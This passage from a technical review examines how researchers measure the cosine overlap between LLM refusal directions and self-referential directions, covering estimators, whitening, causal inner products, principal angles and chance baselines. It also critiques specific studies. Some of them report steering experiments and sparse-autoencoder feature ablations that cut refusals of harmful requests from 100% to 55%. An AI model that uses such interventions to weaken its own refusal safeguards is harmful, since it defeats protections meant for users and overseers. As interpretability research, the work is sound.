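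Linear discriminant analysis takes the difference in means and multiplies it by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ. If activations vary equally in every direction, the two methods give the same direction. Otherwise, the discriminant direction puts less weight on dimensions where activations vary a lot for other reasons. With fewer examples than dimensions, Σ has no inverse, so researchers usually add a small constant to its diagonal. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a safety audit of vision-language models, adds 0.001.

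### Why a classifier's weights can point away from the concept

The direction that a classifier uses to separate two groups need not be the direction along which the groups differ. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain why with an example of two sensors that record brain activity. The first sensor picks up the signal of interest plus interference from the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), and the second sensor gets as large a weight as the first even though it contains none of the signal.

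In a second example, the average readings are (1.5, 0) in one condition and (−1.5, 0) in the other, so only the first channel differs between conditions. Because the noise in the two channels is correlated, linear discriminant analysis gives weights proportional to (1, 2), putting twice as much weight on the second channel, which carries no information about the condition on its own. The weighted sum has a correlation of 0.92 with the correct label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone. The weights and the difference in means estimate the same contrast from the same data, but the angle between them is 63°, a cosine of 0.45.

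Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, which extracts a signal, and the difference in means a pattern, which shows how the signal appears in the data. They also provide a way to turn one into the other, which is to multiply the weights by the covariance of the data:

$$a = \Sigma_x w$$

In the second example, this correction turns (1, 2) back into a multiple of (1, 0). *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies the same correction to the weights of support vector machines.

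A self-referential classifier might put a large negative weight on an unrelated feature, such as tone or text length, to cancel it out. If that feature is tone, and the refusal direction has a positive component along it, the negative weight would make the cosine between the two directions negative, even if self-reference has nothing to do with tone.

### A worked example with two dimensions

The choice of estimator can substantially change the measured overlap. Suppose the differences in means are (1, 1) for refusal and (1, −1) for self-reference. Their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so the directions are perpendicular.

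Now suppose that activations have a variance of 4 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, with no correlation between them, so the covariance is diag(4, 1). The discriminant directions are

$$\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.25\\1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.25\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The two directions found by linear discriminant analysis have a dot product of 0.0625 − 1 = −0.9375, and each has a squared length of 1.0625. Their cosine is therefore −0.88, an angle of about 152°. The two contrasts agree in the first dimension and disagree in the second. Linear discriminant analysis shrinks the first dimension, so the second largely determines the cosine. If the variances of the two dimensions were swapped, the cosine would be +0.88.

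Something similar may explain the low cosines that Li and colleagues report. The cosines between their logistic classifiers' directions never exceeded 0.25 in absolute value, across five models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. But when they analysed the differences in means for the same six states, a single component accounted for 68% to 97% of the variance. They interpret this component as a general signal that someone has modified the prompt, and argue that the classifiers isolate what is specific to each state.

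That is a sensible choice for telling the states apart, but the "near-orthogonal" result partly reflects how the directions were estimated. A study that used differences in means might have reported substantial overlap in the same data. The evidence for this is indirect, because one or two unusually long difference vectors could also account for much of the variance. In the smallest model, the classifiers were only 63% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, and directions that mostly fit noise tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway.

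### Whitening

One response to uneven variance is to change the definition of the angle. Whitening rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction, and the cosine is then taken in the rescaled space. The general formula is

$$\cos_M(a,b) = \frac{a^\top M b}{\sqrt{(a^\top M a)(b^\top M b)}}$$

where *M* is a matrix that sets how much each dimension counts. If *M* is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary cosine. The correct *M* for whitening depends on what kind of vector *a* and *b* are. Yao and colleagues separate displacements, such as a difference in means, from the weights of a classifier. Stretching a dimension to twice its size doubles a displacement along it, but the matching weight has to halve for the classifier to keep giving the same output. As a result, displacements need *M* = Σ⁻¹ and classifier weights need *M* = Σ.

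Applied to the worked example, the formula gives the following cosines:

| Vectors | Ordinary cosine | With Σ⁻¹ | With Σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in means, (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | **−0.60** | 0.60 |
| Discriminant directions, (0.25, 1) and (0.25, −1) | −0.88 | −0.97 | **−0.60** |

The bold values use the correct matrix for each estimator's vectors, and the conflict between 0 and −0.88 disappears. Using the wrong matrix is worse here than not whitening at all, because it reverses the sign for the differences in means.

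Good evidence supports using the covariance-weighted cosine to compare classifiers. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) trained logistic classifiers on activations from three models, using 24 datasets about truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. They then tested how well a classifier trained on one dataset worked on another. The weighted cosine between the two datasets' classifiers explained at least 93% of the variation in performance in every condition, compared with 6% to 72% for the ordinary cosine. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests a reason for the difference. The activations it studied had fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192, so the ordinary cosine between two classifiers includes thousands of dimensions that hardly affect their output.

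These results do not apply directly to refusal directions. When Ying and colleagues replaced the logistic classifiers with differences in means, the share of variation explained fell to 79%. They also measured only how well classifiers that detect a concept transfer between datasets, whereas a refusal direction is useful mainly because it controls behaviour.

Whitening differences in means also poses a practical problem because Σ⁻¹ gives the most weight to the dimensions that vary least. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) estimates each layer's covariance from 600 prompts. Six hundred points can vary along at most 599 dimensions, far fewer than the residual stream of a typical chat model has. The estimated variance along the remaining dimensions is zero, so after the method adds a constant of 0.001, the inverse there is 1,000. Any part of a direction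 that lies in those dimensions can dominate the whitened cosine, and its weight depends on the researcher's choice of constant.

In the same study, the result depends strongly on the layer. The whitened cosine between the two directions is 0.47 at the first layer, almost exactly 0 at layer 9, and −0.23 at layer 30. The 34 listed values average about −0.04, which alone would suggest that the directions are unrelated, even though their cosine is positive early in the model and negative late. Kim and colleagues' cosines of −0.07 and −0.17 are also averages over layers, so the values at individual layers could vary in a similar way.

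Researchers can avoid choosing *M* by taking the dot product of a displacement with a classifier's weights, because this product stays the same under any change of scale or basis. It is also easier to interpret than an angle. In the worked example, adding the refusal displacement (1, 1) changes the score of the self-reference classifier (0.25, −1) by −0.75. The gap between the two self-reference groups is 1.25 on the same scale, so adding the refusal displacement moves the score by 60% of that gap in the opposite direction.

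### The causal inner product

Whitening takes its definition of an angle from the spread of activations. Another approach starts from the model's outputs. To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of its final activation *λ* with a vector *γ* for each token in its vocabulary, called an unembedding vector. The probabilities depend only on these dot products. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that any invertible matrix *A* therefore leaves the outputs unchanged if it acts on the two sides in opposite ways:

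$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)\cdot(A\gamma) = \lambda\cdot\gamma$$

A model's outputs alone do not determine the ordinary (Euclidean) angle between final activations. For example, doubling the first number in every final activation and halving the first number in every unembedding vector does not change the text the model writes. But it turns the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0.6.

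Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, ask which definition of an angle would then be meaningful. Their answer relies on causally separable concepts, meaning concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as a word's language and whether it refers to a man or a woman. Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one that makes the directions for any two such concepts perpendicular. They estimate it from *C*, the covariance of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. It has one form for unembedding vectors and another for activations:

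$$\langle \gamma_1, \gamma_2\rangle = \gamma_1^\top C^{-1}\gamma_2 \qquad \langle \lambda_1, \lambda_2\rangle = \lambda_1^\top C\,\lambda_2$$

Refusal and self-referential directions are displacements in the residual stream, so they need the second form, which uses *C* rather than its inverse. Adding a direction to the final activation raises the scores of some tokens and lowers the scores of others. In this form, the causal cosine between two directions is the correlation between these changes across the whole vocabulary. If the refusal and self-referential directions both raised the scores of "I" and "sorry" and lowered the scores of the same other tokens, their causal cosine would be high.

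The second form strictly applies only to the final activation. Researchers usually take refusal directions from earlier layers, and using *C* there assumes that the later layers preserve the relevant geometry. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* criticizes the approach, reporting that the perpendicular directions found in this line of work appear practically everywhere, including where they should not. According to Yao and colleagues, critics argue that high-dimensional spaces and whitening can both produce near-perpendicular directions regardless of the concepts involved. If so, a causal cosine near zero would be weak evidence that refusal and self-reference are separable.

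### How far the Euclidean angle is arbitrary

If the same argument applied to the whole residual stream, Euclidean cosines between refusal and self-reference would mean very little. Someone could stretch the space at will, adjust every layer to compensate, and obtain an identical model with different angles. In most current open models, including the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, a step called RMS normalisation prevents this. Before a layer processes the residual stream *x*, it divides *x* by its root mean square and multiplies each of the *n* dimensions by a learned gain *g*:

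$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

The normalisation layer divides each activation *x* by a number proportional to its length. Doubling the first dimension would double the length of (1, 0) but leave the length of (0, 1) unchanged, so the layer would divide them by different amounts. No fixed adjustment to the layer's weights can correct this for every possible activation. The only changes of basis compatible with the normalisation are those that multiply all lengths by the same factor: rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, all of which preserve cosines.

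The Euclidean angle between two directions in the residual stream of such a model is therefore a real property of the network. But after the final normalisation, multiplying the gain in any dimension by a nonzero constant and dividing the unembedding weights in that dimension by the same constant leaves every output unchanged, so cosines measured there are partly arbitrary. Yao and colleagues show that the same is true of queries and keys, the vectors that attention uses to match tokens.

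Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer some support for using the ordinary (Euclidean) cosine. They use a simplified mathematical model of next-token prediction to argue that gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to make the representations of independent concepts almost perpendicular in Euclidean terms, even though the training objective doesn't require it. Some of their theory's predictions also held in Llama 2. This makes the ordinary cosine a reasonable default, but it may not be the most informative measure for two particular directions in a chat model, where the tendency isn't guaranteed to hold.

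A cosine of exactly 1 or −1 between two displacements is the same under every inner product, because any invertible change of basis keeps parallel vectors parallel. A cosine of 0 can change with the inner product, as the worked example shows. Studies that report refusal and self-reference as nearly perpendicular therefore depend much more on the choice of inner product than a study that found them nearly identical would.

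### From single directions to subspaces

Representing refusal may require more than one direction, as Joad and colleagues' 11 categories suggest, and the same may be true of self-reference. Several directions span a subspace, such as a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Researchers compare two subspaces through their principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on.

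To compute the principal angles between two subspaces, a researcher finds perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace, makes them the columns of two matrices *U* and *V*, and takes the singular values of *U*ᵀ*V*, which are the cosines of the angles. Like an ordinary cosine, these values depend on the inner product, so any whitening has to come before finding the unit vectors.

Comparing subspaces can reveal overlap that separate cosines understate. Suppose refusal spans the plane of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and self-reference is the single direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.71). The self-reference direction has a cosine of 0.5 with each refusal direction, so each accounts for 25% of its squared length. Its cosine with the plane is √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71, so half of its squared length lies within the refusal subspace. If there were ten perpendicular refusal directions and self-reference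 had a cosine of only 0.1 with each, its cosine with the whole subspace would be about 0.32.

But the largest cosine also grows with the size of the subspace for reasons unrelated to the concepts. Adding a direction to a subspace can't lower its best match with another vector, because the previous best match is still available. Usually the new direction raises it a little. For a fixed vector and a randomly chosen subspace of *k* dimensions, in a space of *n* dimensions, the typical cosine is

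$$\sqrt{k/n}$$

The cosine between a fixed direction and its projection onto a random *k*-dimensional subspace is typically about √(*k*/*n*), where *n* is the dimension of the residual stream. With *n* = 4,096, this is about 0.016 for a single random direction, 0.06 for a 16-dimensional subspace, 0.125 for 64 dimensions and 0.25 for 256. For two random subspaces of *k* and *m* dimensions, the largest principal cosine is roughly (√*k* + √*m*)/√*n* when neither *k* nor *m* is very small, or about 0.22 for two 50-dimensional subspaces. A cosine of 0.22 is therefore far above chance for two single directions, but it is about what chance produces as the largest cosine between two 50-dimensional subspaces. Computing cosines for 160 combinations of layer and token position and reporting the largest also raises the value expected by chance.

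The average squared cosine over all the principal angles is a fairer summary than the largest cosine alone. For two random 50-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions, the average is about 1.2%, while the square of the largest cosine is almost 5%. Real activations are spread far less evenly across dimensions than random subspaces are, so these figures are best read as lower limits on the overlap expected by chance.

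Even a complete set of principal angles describes only how two subspaces are oriented relative to each other, and information about a concept can lie outside its own subspace. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a two-dimensional space in which one axis encodes whether a verb is singular or plural and the other encodes which verb it is. If "walk" only ever appears in the plural and "go" only in the singular, the second axis is enough to tell whether the verb is singular or plural, although it is perpendicular to the first. Refusal and self-reference could likewise occupy perpendicular subspaces and still be correlated, if the prompts that evoke one also tend to evoke the other.

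## What overlap has been measured between refusal and self-referential directions?

Only a few studies report the cosine between a refusal direction and a self-referential one, and two of them make it part of their main argument. Dadfar found 0.063 in Llama 3.1 70B and −0.026 (91.5°) in the 8B version. Khindkar and Povarova found 0.252 (about 75°) in Gemma 2 9B. Both papers are small preprints by independent researchers.

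### Self-examination in Llama 3.1

Dadfar recorded the 8B model's last-layer activations for "glint" in the self-examinations and the lake texts. The average cosine between pairs of activations was 0.96 within the self-examinations, 0.97 within the lake texts, and 0.53 when the pair included one activation from each. The two groups are therefore tight clusters whose centres point nearly 60° apart, and the direction runs from one centre to the other.

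That is a wide gap for a single word, but self-reference may account for only part of it. The model uses the last layer's output to predict the next token, and different words follow "glint" in the two kinds of text. A description of a lake might continue with "off the water" and a self-examination with "of recognition". Measuring "glint" in two unrelated scenes, such as a lake and a jeweller's window, would show how much of the gap a change of subject alone produces.

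In the test on 20 new introspective prompts and 20 others, the groups' average projections onto the direction differed by 4.27 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*, 95% confidence interval 3.08 to 6.51). A pilot with five prompts per group had given 8.87, which Dadfar attributes to the small sample. Only one of the 40 prompts, about CPU architecture, fell where the two groups overlap. Dadfar attributes its high projection to frequent use of the word "processing". The direction may respond to computing vocabulary as well as to self-examination, but one prompt isn't enough to tell how much.

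To test whether the direction affects what the model writes, Dadfar added it to the residual stream during a long self-examination. Dadfar prompted the model to write 1,000 numbered observations of what happens when it processes the question "what are you?", and let it invent words for what it found. A second version of the prompt adds the denial of an inner life. Each of the two Llama models completed 50 runs of each prompt with steering and 50 without. Dadfar then counted introspective words, such as "pulse" and "shimmer", per 1,000 characters.

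In the 70B model, steering raised the number of introspective words from 13.8 to 16.6 with the neutral prompt and from 10.5 to 13.6 with the denying prompt. The combined increase was 0.59 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the 8B model. Mechanical terms such as "statistical" did not become more common, and tasks such as writing a recipe produced almost no introspective words under steering. In the 8B model, steering with each of five random directions led to third-person analysis, while the real direction led to first-person descriptions of hesitation and discomfort. Prompt wording had about twice as large an effect as steering. Without steering, the denying prompt lowered the number of introspective words by 1.17 standard deviations.

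This is reasonable evidence that the direction influences introspective language, but weaker evidence that it increases self-examination, because the outcome is a word count. The word "glint" appears in the steered 70B outputs that Dadfar quotes, and some steered 8B runs produced it as their final word, although neither prompt contains it. Part of the effect may be vocabulary carried over from the texts used to extract the direction.

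Dadfar's main claim is that introspective words track the model's internal activity. In 50 unsteered runs of the 70B model, activation lengths were more similar from one token to the next when the output had more words like "loop" and "recursive", with a correlation of 0.44. In texts about roller coasters, knitting and other looping things, such words were nine times as common, but the correlation was 0.05. A similar pattern appeared in Qwen 2.5 32B with different words. These results have little bearing on the overlap with refusal because they concern the overall length of activations, not their component along the self-examination direction. Dadfar also did not extract such a direction from Qwen, so there is no Qwen cosine to compare with the Llama ones.

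Because the wording of the prompt had such a strong effect, Dadfar proposes a "permission gate" that controls how much self-examination reaches the output, and describes this gate as functionally independent of refusal. The main evidence is the cosine of 0.063 between the directions for refusal and self-examination. But on this account self-examination is what the gate controls, and Dadfar did not extract a direction for the gate itself, so the gate's relation to refusal remains unmeasured. If safety training does suppress self-reports, a link with refusal would be most likely at the gate.

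### Missing details behind the Llama cosines

Dadfar refers to the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues but does not state which layer, token position or prompts produced the version used in the comparison. Arditi and colleagues chose a layer separately for each model and excluded the last fifth of the network. If Dadfar did the same, he compared a refusal direction from earlier in the network with a self-examination direction from its very end. Even directions for closely related concepts could then have a low cosine similarity.

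Another drawback of the last layer is that common software returns its activations after the final normalisation, where cosines are partly arbitrary. If Dadfar's activations come from that point, the reported cosines are partly arbitrary too.

Dadfar steered at the other end of the network, at layer 2 of 32 in the 8B model and layer 5 of 80 in the 70B model, because steering there increased introspective words the most. The added vector passes through nearly the whole network, including the layers where refusal develops, so its initial angle to a refusal direction is a poor predictor of its effect.

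Dadfar describes extracting the direction once, from the 8B model, and using it in all later experiments. But the 8B model's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and the 70B model's has 8,192, so a vector from one cannot be added to the other or compared with its refusal direction. Dadfar presumably extracted a second direction from the 70B model, without describing how. The cosines of 0.96, 0.97 and 0.53 belong to the 8B model, so its refusal cosine of −0.026 is better documented than the 70B model's headline value of 0.063. The public archive that Dadfar submitted in February 2026 is meant to include the saved direction vectors, and a separate repository holds the code, so other researchers may be able to settle these points.

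The 70B experiments and the main 8B steering runs also used weights rounded to 4 bits, and Dadfar acknowledges not checking the findings at full precision. The rounding is probably a smaller concern than the choice of layers, since it would affect both directions, but it adds some uncertainty to a value as close to zero as −0.026.

The claim that steering leaves refusal intact depends on three harmful prompts, all of which the steered model refused. If the chance of a failure on each prompt is *p*, the chance of three refusals is (1 − *p*)³. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% bound on the failure rate:

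$$(1-p)^3 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.63$$

The result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 63%. If steering made the model comply with one harmful prompt in five, the model would still refuse all three prompts about half the time. Bringing the upper limit below 5% would take 59 prompts without a failure. Dadfar calls the check preliminary at one point but elsewhere states that refusal is fully preserved, which three prompts are too few to establish.

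### Requests for hidden instructions in Gemma 2

Khindkar and Povarova measured both directions at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers, at the last token before the reply. They fitted a support vector machine to each contrast, with ten prompts per group and the same factual questions in both. The cosine between the two directions was 0.252. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the cosine was 0.28 at layer 12, a similar relative depth, and rose to 0.39 by layer 20.

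The ten "self-reference" prompts in this study ask Gemma to reveal its hidden instructions or system message. None asks it to examine its own processing or say whether it has experiences. Five also mention safety, refusal or red-teaming (testing a model with hostile prompts), as in "List every topic you are configured to refuse". A direction from these prompts could overlap with a harm direction because of that subject matter, even if introspection is unrelated to harm.

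The shared factual questions could also raise the cosine, as in the earlier example of three groups at the corners of an equilateral triangle. To address this, Khindkar and Povarova use a third classifier to separate harmful requests directly from questions about the model, which it does perfectly. On its scale, harmful requests average +81.2, questions about the model −78.4, and factual questions +2.9. They conclude that the shared factual questions do not explain the geometry.

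The third classifier shows that the two kinds of request differ, but it doesn't rule out the effect of sharing the factual questions. If the three groups formed an equilateral triangle, sharing the factual questions would produce a cosine of 0.5. The factual questions would also fall near the middle of the classifier's scale, because each corner of an equilateral triangle is level with the midpoint of the opposite side.

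Other figures in the study allow a rough check. The difference-in-means vectors for harmful requests and for questions about the model have lengths of 145.8 and 132.6. If the classifier's scale uses the same units and prompts, the averages of those two groups are at least 81.2 + 78.4 = 159.6 apart. The law of cosines then limits the cosine between the two difference-in-means vectors, which Khindkar and Povarova do not report:

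$$\cos\theta \le \frac{145.8^2 + 132.6^2 - 159.6^2}{2 \times 145.8 \times 132.6} \approx 0.35$$

This is below the 0.5 that three equally distant groups would give, so the shared comparison group could account for all the positive overlap. It is also lower than most cosines that Joad and colleagues found between refusal categories in the same model, so on this estimate, harmful requests and questions about hidden instructions are less alike than most pairs of those categories.

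Khindkar and Povarova also computed a difference-in-means refusal direction from their own prompts. Its cosine similarity was 0.68 with the support vector machine's harm direction and 0.24 with the self-reference direction. They interpret the 0.68 as a sign that the usual refusal direction mixes separable components. A simpler explanation is that the refusal and harm directions, which come from the same 20 prompts at the same layer and token, are about 47° apart because they were computed with different estimators. With so few prompts in 3,584 dimensions, the part of the support vector machine's direction that is orthogonal to the difference in means need not represent anything about refusal.

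One experiment tested whether Gemma's refusals of harmful requests and its refusals of questions about itself can change separately. It used a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 to find the features most associated with each kind of request, then set each group of features to zero in turn. Zeroing the harm-related features cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55%, while refusals of questions about the model stayed at 100%. Zeroing the self-reference features cut refusals of questions about the model to 35%, and refusals of harmful requests only to 95%. Zeroing random features changed neither rate.

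The fall to 35% overstates the change, because it comes from a classifier that looks for refusal phrases. A language model classified 40% of the same replies as formal refusals and 50% as deflections, so Gemma was still declining in most replies, but often in different words. The experiment also removed groups of features, not the two directions whose cosine similarity is 0.252, so it is only indirect evidence about those directions.

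Two results, each weak on its own, suggest that the two kinds of refusal have more in common in later layers. At layer 31 of the 9B model, removing harm-related features also made Gemma more forthcoming about itself, by 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 5 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 1.35). The harm-related features at that layer include apologies and safety warnings, which could appear in both kinds of refusal. In the 2B model, the cosine reached 0.39 at layer 20, which is at about the same relative depth.

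A further experiment added one category's difference-in-means direction to prompts from the other. With the harm direction added, Gemma still declined most questions about itself but gave different reasons. When asked for its safety guidelines, it had originally introduced itself as an open-weights AI assistant, but now replied that it could not provide information that might be used to harm others. The frequency of safety terms such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for random directions. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests had a smaller effect, raising the frequency of phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens, compared with 0.22 for a random direction.

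Khindkar and Povarova describe this asymmetry as roughly tenfold and suggest that the harm direction carries refusal vocabulary while the self-reference direction mostly detects the category. However, the gains they report, 7.8 and 2.5 terms per 100 tokens, differ by a factor of about three. The counts also use different word lists, and the safety list includes the all-purpose phrase "I cannot provide", as they acknowledge. Some asymmetry still seems real, because in the 2B model the harm direction raised safety terms from 1.72 to 6.37, while the reverse intervention raised self-descriptions only from 0 to 0.53. Cosine similarity can't capture this difference because it is the same whichever vector comes first.

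### The reported values side by side

The table adds two studies to these results. Kim and colleagues compared a safety direction with claims of consciousness, and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* compared refusal with the assistant axis. A positive cosine means the refusal direction points partly towards the first side of the self-referential contrast.

| Study | Model (stream width) | Layer and token position | Self-referential contrast and estimator | Cosine with refusal |
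|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dadfar | Llama 3.1 70B (8,192) | Refusal: not stated. Self-reference: not described for this model | Self-examination or a lake scene; difference in means | 0.063 |
| Dadfar | Llama 3.1 8B (4,096) | Refusal: not stated. Self-reference: last layer, at "glint" | Self-examination or a lake scene; difference in means | −0.026 |
| Khindkar and Povarova | Gemma 2 9B (3,584) | Layer 20, last token before the reply | Questions about instructions or factual questions; support vector machine for both directions | 0.252 |
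| Khindkar and Povarova | Gemma 2 9B (3,584) | Layer 20, last token before the reply | Same contrast; support vector machine, compared with a difference-in-means refusal direction | 0.24 |
| Khindkar and Povarova | Gemma 2 2B (2,304) | Layers 12 to 20, last token before the reply | Questions about instructions or factual questions; support vector machine for both directions | 0.28 to 0.39 |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, base (4,096) | Average over layers | Affirming or denying consciousness | −0.07 |
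| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned (4,096) | Average over layers | Affirming or denying consciousness | −0.17 |
| *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* | Llama 3.1 8B (4,096) | Layer 20; last prompt token for refusal, reply for the axis | Default assistant or other characters; difference in means | −0.118 |
| *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* | Qwen 2.5 7B (3,584) | Layer 20; last prompt token for refusal, reply for the axis | Default assistant or other characters; difference in means | −0.060 |

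All the cosine similarities lie between −0.17 and 0.39, so at most about 15% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. None of the self-referential directions is the same as the refusal direction. Whether values this small differ from chance depends on the model and the estimator, and several rows are based on very few prompts.

Averaging the cosines in the table would have no clear meaning, because their signs depend on how each study set up its contrast. For example, the self-examination direction may point partly opposite to the assistant axis, so refusal's negative cosine with the axis and its positive cosine with self-examination could describe the same relation.

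The largest values all come from Gemma, but Gemma is also the only model for which the researchers used support vector machines and a shared comparison group, and the only one whose self-referential prompts are mostly requests the model refuses. Any of these differences could explain its higher cosines. The three results from instruction-tuned 8B Llama models are easier to compare because the models have the same width and nearly the same design, but they still range from −0.026 to −0.17. The cause of that spread is also unclear, because the studies used different contrasts and layers.

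Changing only the layer can reverse the sign of the cosine. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the cosine between the refusal direction and the assistant axis is 0.062 at layer 14 and −0.060 at layer 20. To isolate the effect of the contrast, researchers would need to extract all four self-referential directions from one model with the same estimator, compare each with the same refusal direction, and repeat this at every layer.

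## How large must a cosine be before it means anything?

The measured cosines lie between −0.17 and 0.39. Two unrelated directions would almost never have a cosine of exactly zero, so whether these values are small or large depends on the null distribution, the spread of cosines that unrelated directions would give. The simplest way to calculate this distribution makes it far too narrow.

### Random directions

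The simplest null distribution treats both directions as random, with every direction equally likely. Rotating the whole space doesn't change a cosine, so one direction can lie along the first axis, as (1, 0, 0, …). The cosine is then the first number in the other unit vector. The squares of that vector's *d* numbers add up to 1, and no dimension is special, so each square averages 1/*d*. Positive and negative values are equally likely. This gives

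$$\text{mean} = 0 \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \qquad \text{mean absolute value} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

In thousands of dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is almost exactly normally distributed, and *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) calculates that over 99.7% of random pairs fall within three standard deviations of zero. In a residual stream of width 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, so three standard deviations is about 0.047. A typical random pair has a cosine of about 0.012 in absolute value. One of Dadfar's random control directions had a cosine of 0.006 with the self-examination direction, as expected for a random pair.

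Dadfar's cosine of 0.063 between self-examination and refusal comes from a model of width 8,192, where the cosines of random pairs have a standard deviation of 0.011, so it is 5.7 standard deviations from zero. The −0.026 from the model of width 4,096 is 1.7 standard deviations from zero, and about one random pair in ten would be at least that far away. The 0.252 that Khindkar and Povarova found at width 3,584 is 15 standard deviations from zero.

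A cosine of 0.063 can fairly be called "nearly perpendicular", but if this null were correct, it would be false to call it "no more overlap than chance". Khindkar and Povarova mention that some researchers call any cosine below 0.1 near-orthogonal. At width 8,192, a cosine of 0.1 is nine standard deviations from zero. A fixed threshold describes the angle but doesn't measure how surprising it is, because that depends on the number of dimensions.

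### Effective dimension

Real activations don't use every dimension equally. Suppose *x* and *y* are independent random vectors with mean zero and covariance Σ. Their dot product has a variance of tr(Σ²), and the squared length of each averages tr Σ, where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. The spread of the cosine is then roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{\text{tr}(\Sigma^2)}}{\text{tr}\,\Sigma} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}} \qquad \text{where} \qquad D = \frac{(\text{tr}\,\Sigma)^2}{\text{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

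*D* is the participation ratio, a standard measure of effective dimension. It equals the full width if all dimensions vary equally and 1 if all the variance lies along a single direction. A few dimensions with large variance reduce it drastically. If one dimension has variance 1,000 and 4,000 others each have variance 1, *D* is only about 25.

At an effective dimension of 100, the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.1, so Dadfar's 0.063 is 0.6 standard deviations from zero. The table shows how much the choice of dimension matters for five of the reported values. The last column gives the effective dimension at which each value would be two standard deviations from zero.

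| Study and model | Cosine | Standard deviations from zero, full width | Standard deviations from zero, effective dimension 100 | Effective dimension needed for two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dadfar, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.063 | 5.7 | 0.6 | about 1,000 |
| Dadfar, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.026 | 1.7 | 0.3 | more than the full width |
| Khindkar and Povarova, Gemma 2 9B | 0.252 | 15 | 2.5 | about 60 |
| *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.118 | 7.6 | 1.2 | about 290 |
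| *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.060 | 3.6 | 0.6 | about 1,100 |

Measured effective dimensions are mostly far below 1,000. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained several small transformers of width 768 and found participation ratios of roughly ten in the middle layers and 70 or more at the last layer. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports 113, 23 and 31 at the last layer of models from the Pythia and Qwen families. The figure of fewer than 100 mentioned earlier, from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, is for a model as wide as Dadfar's larger one.

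Two other studies report different measures that still set bounds on the participation ratio. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) found that 30 principal components account for 40% to 90% of the variance in six models, including Llama 3.1 8B. If 30 components hold a share *s* of the variance, the participation ratio can't exceed 30/*s*², which is about 190 for 40% and 37 for 90%. The activations were pooled from all layers, so single layers could differ. *Your Model Is Leaking* (2026) reports the stable rank, usually defined as the total variance divided by the variance of the largest component. The participation ratio lies between the stable rank and its square. The stable rank is 13.4 for Llama 3.2 1B, which puts the participation ratio between about 13 and 180, and 3.4 for Gemma 3 1B, which puts it between about 3 and 12.

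Wider models may not have proportionally more effective dimensions. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) studied the part of the residual stream closest to the next-token prediction in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. On prompts with one-word answers, this part had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, whatever the model's width. The low number is partly a result of Guda's method, which limits this part to 25 dimensions. Guda also found that effective dimension depends on how varied the prompts are, so it is best measured on prompts like those in the contrast sets.

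If the effective dimension is between 20 and 200, the standard deviation of a chance cosine is between 0.07 and 0.22. None of Dadfar's values would then stand out from chance, and 0.252 would be between 1.1 and 3.6 standard deviations from zero.

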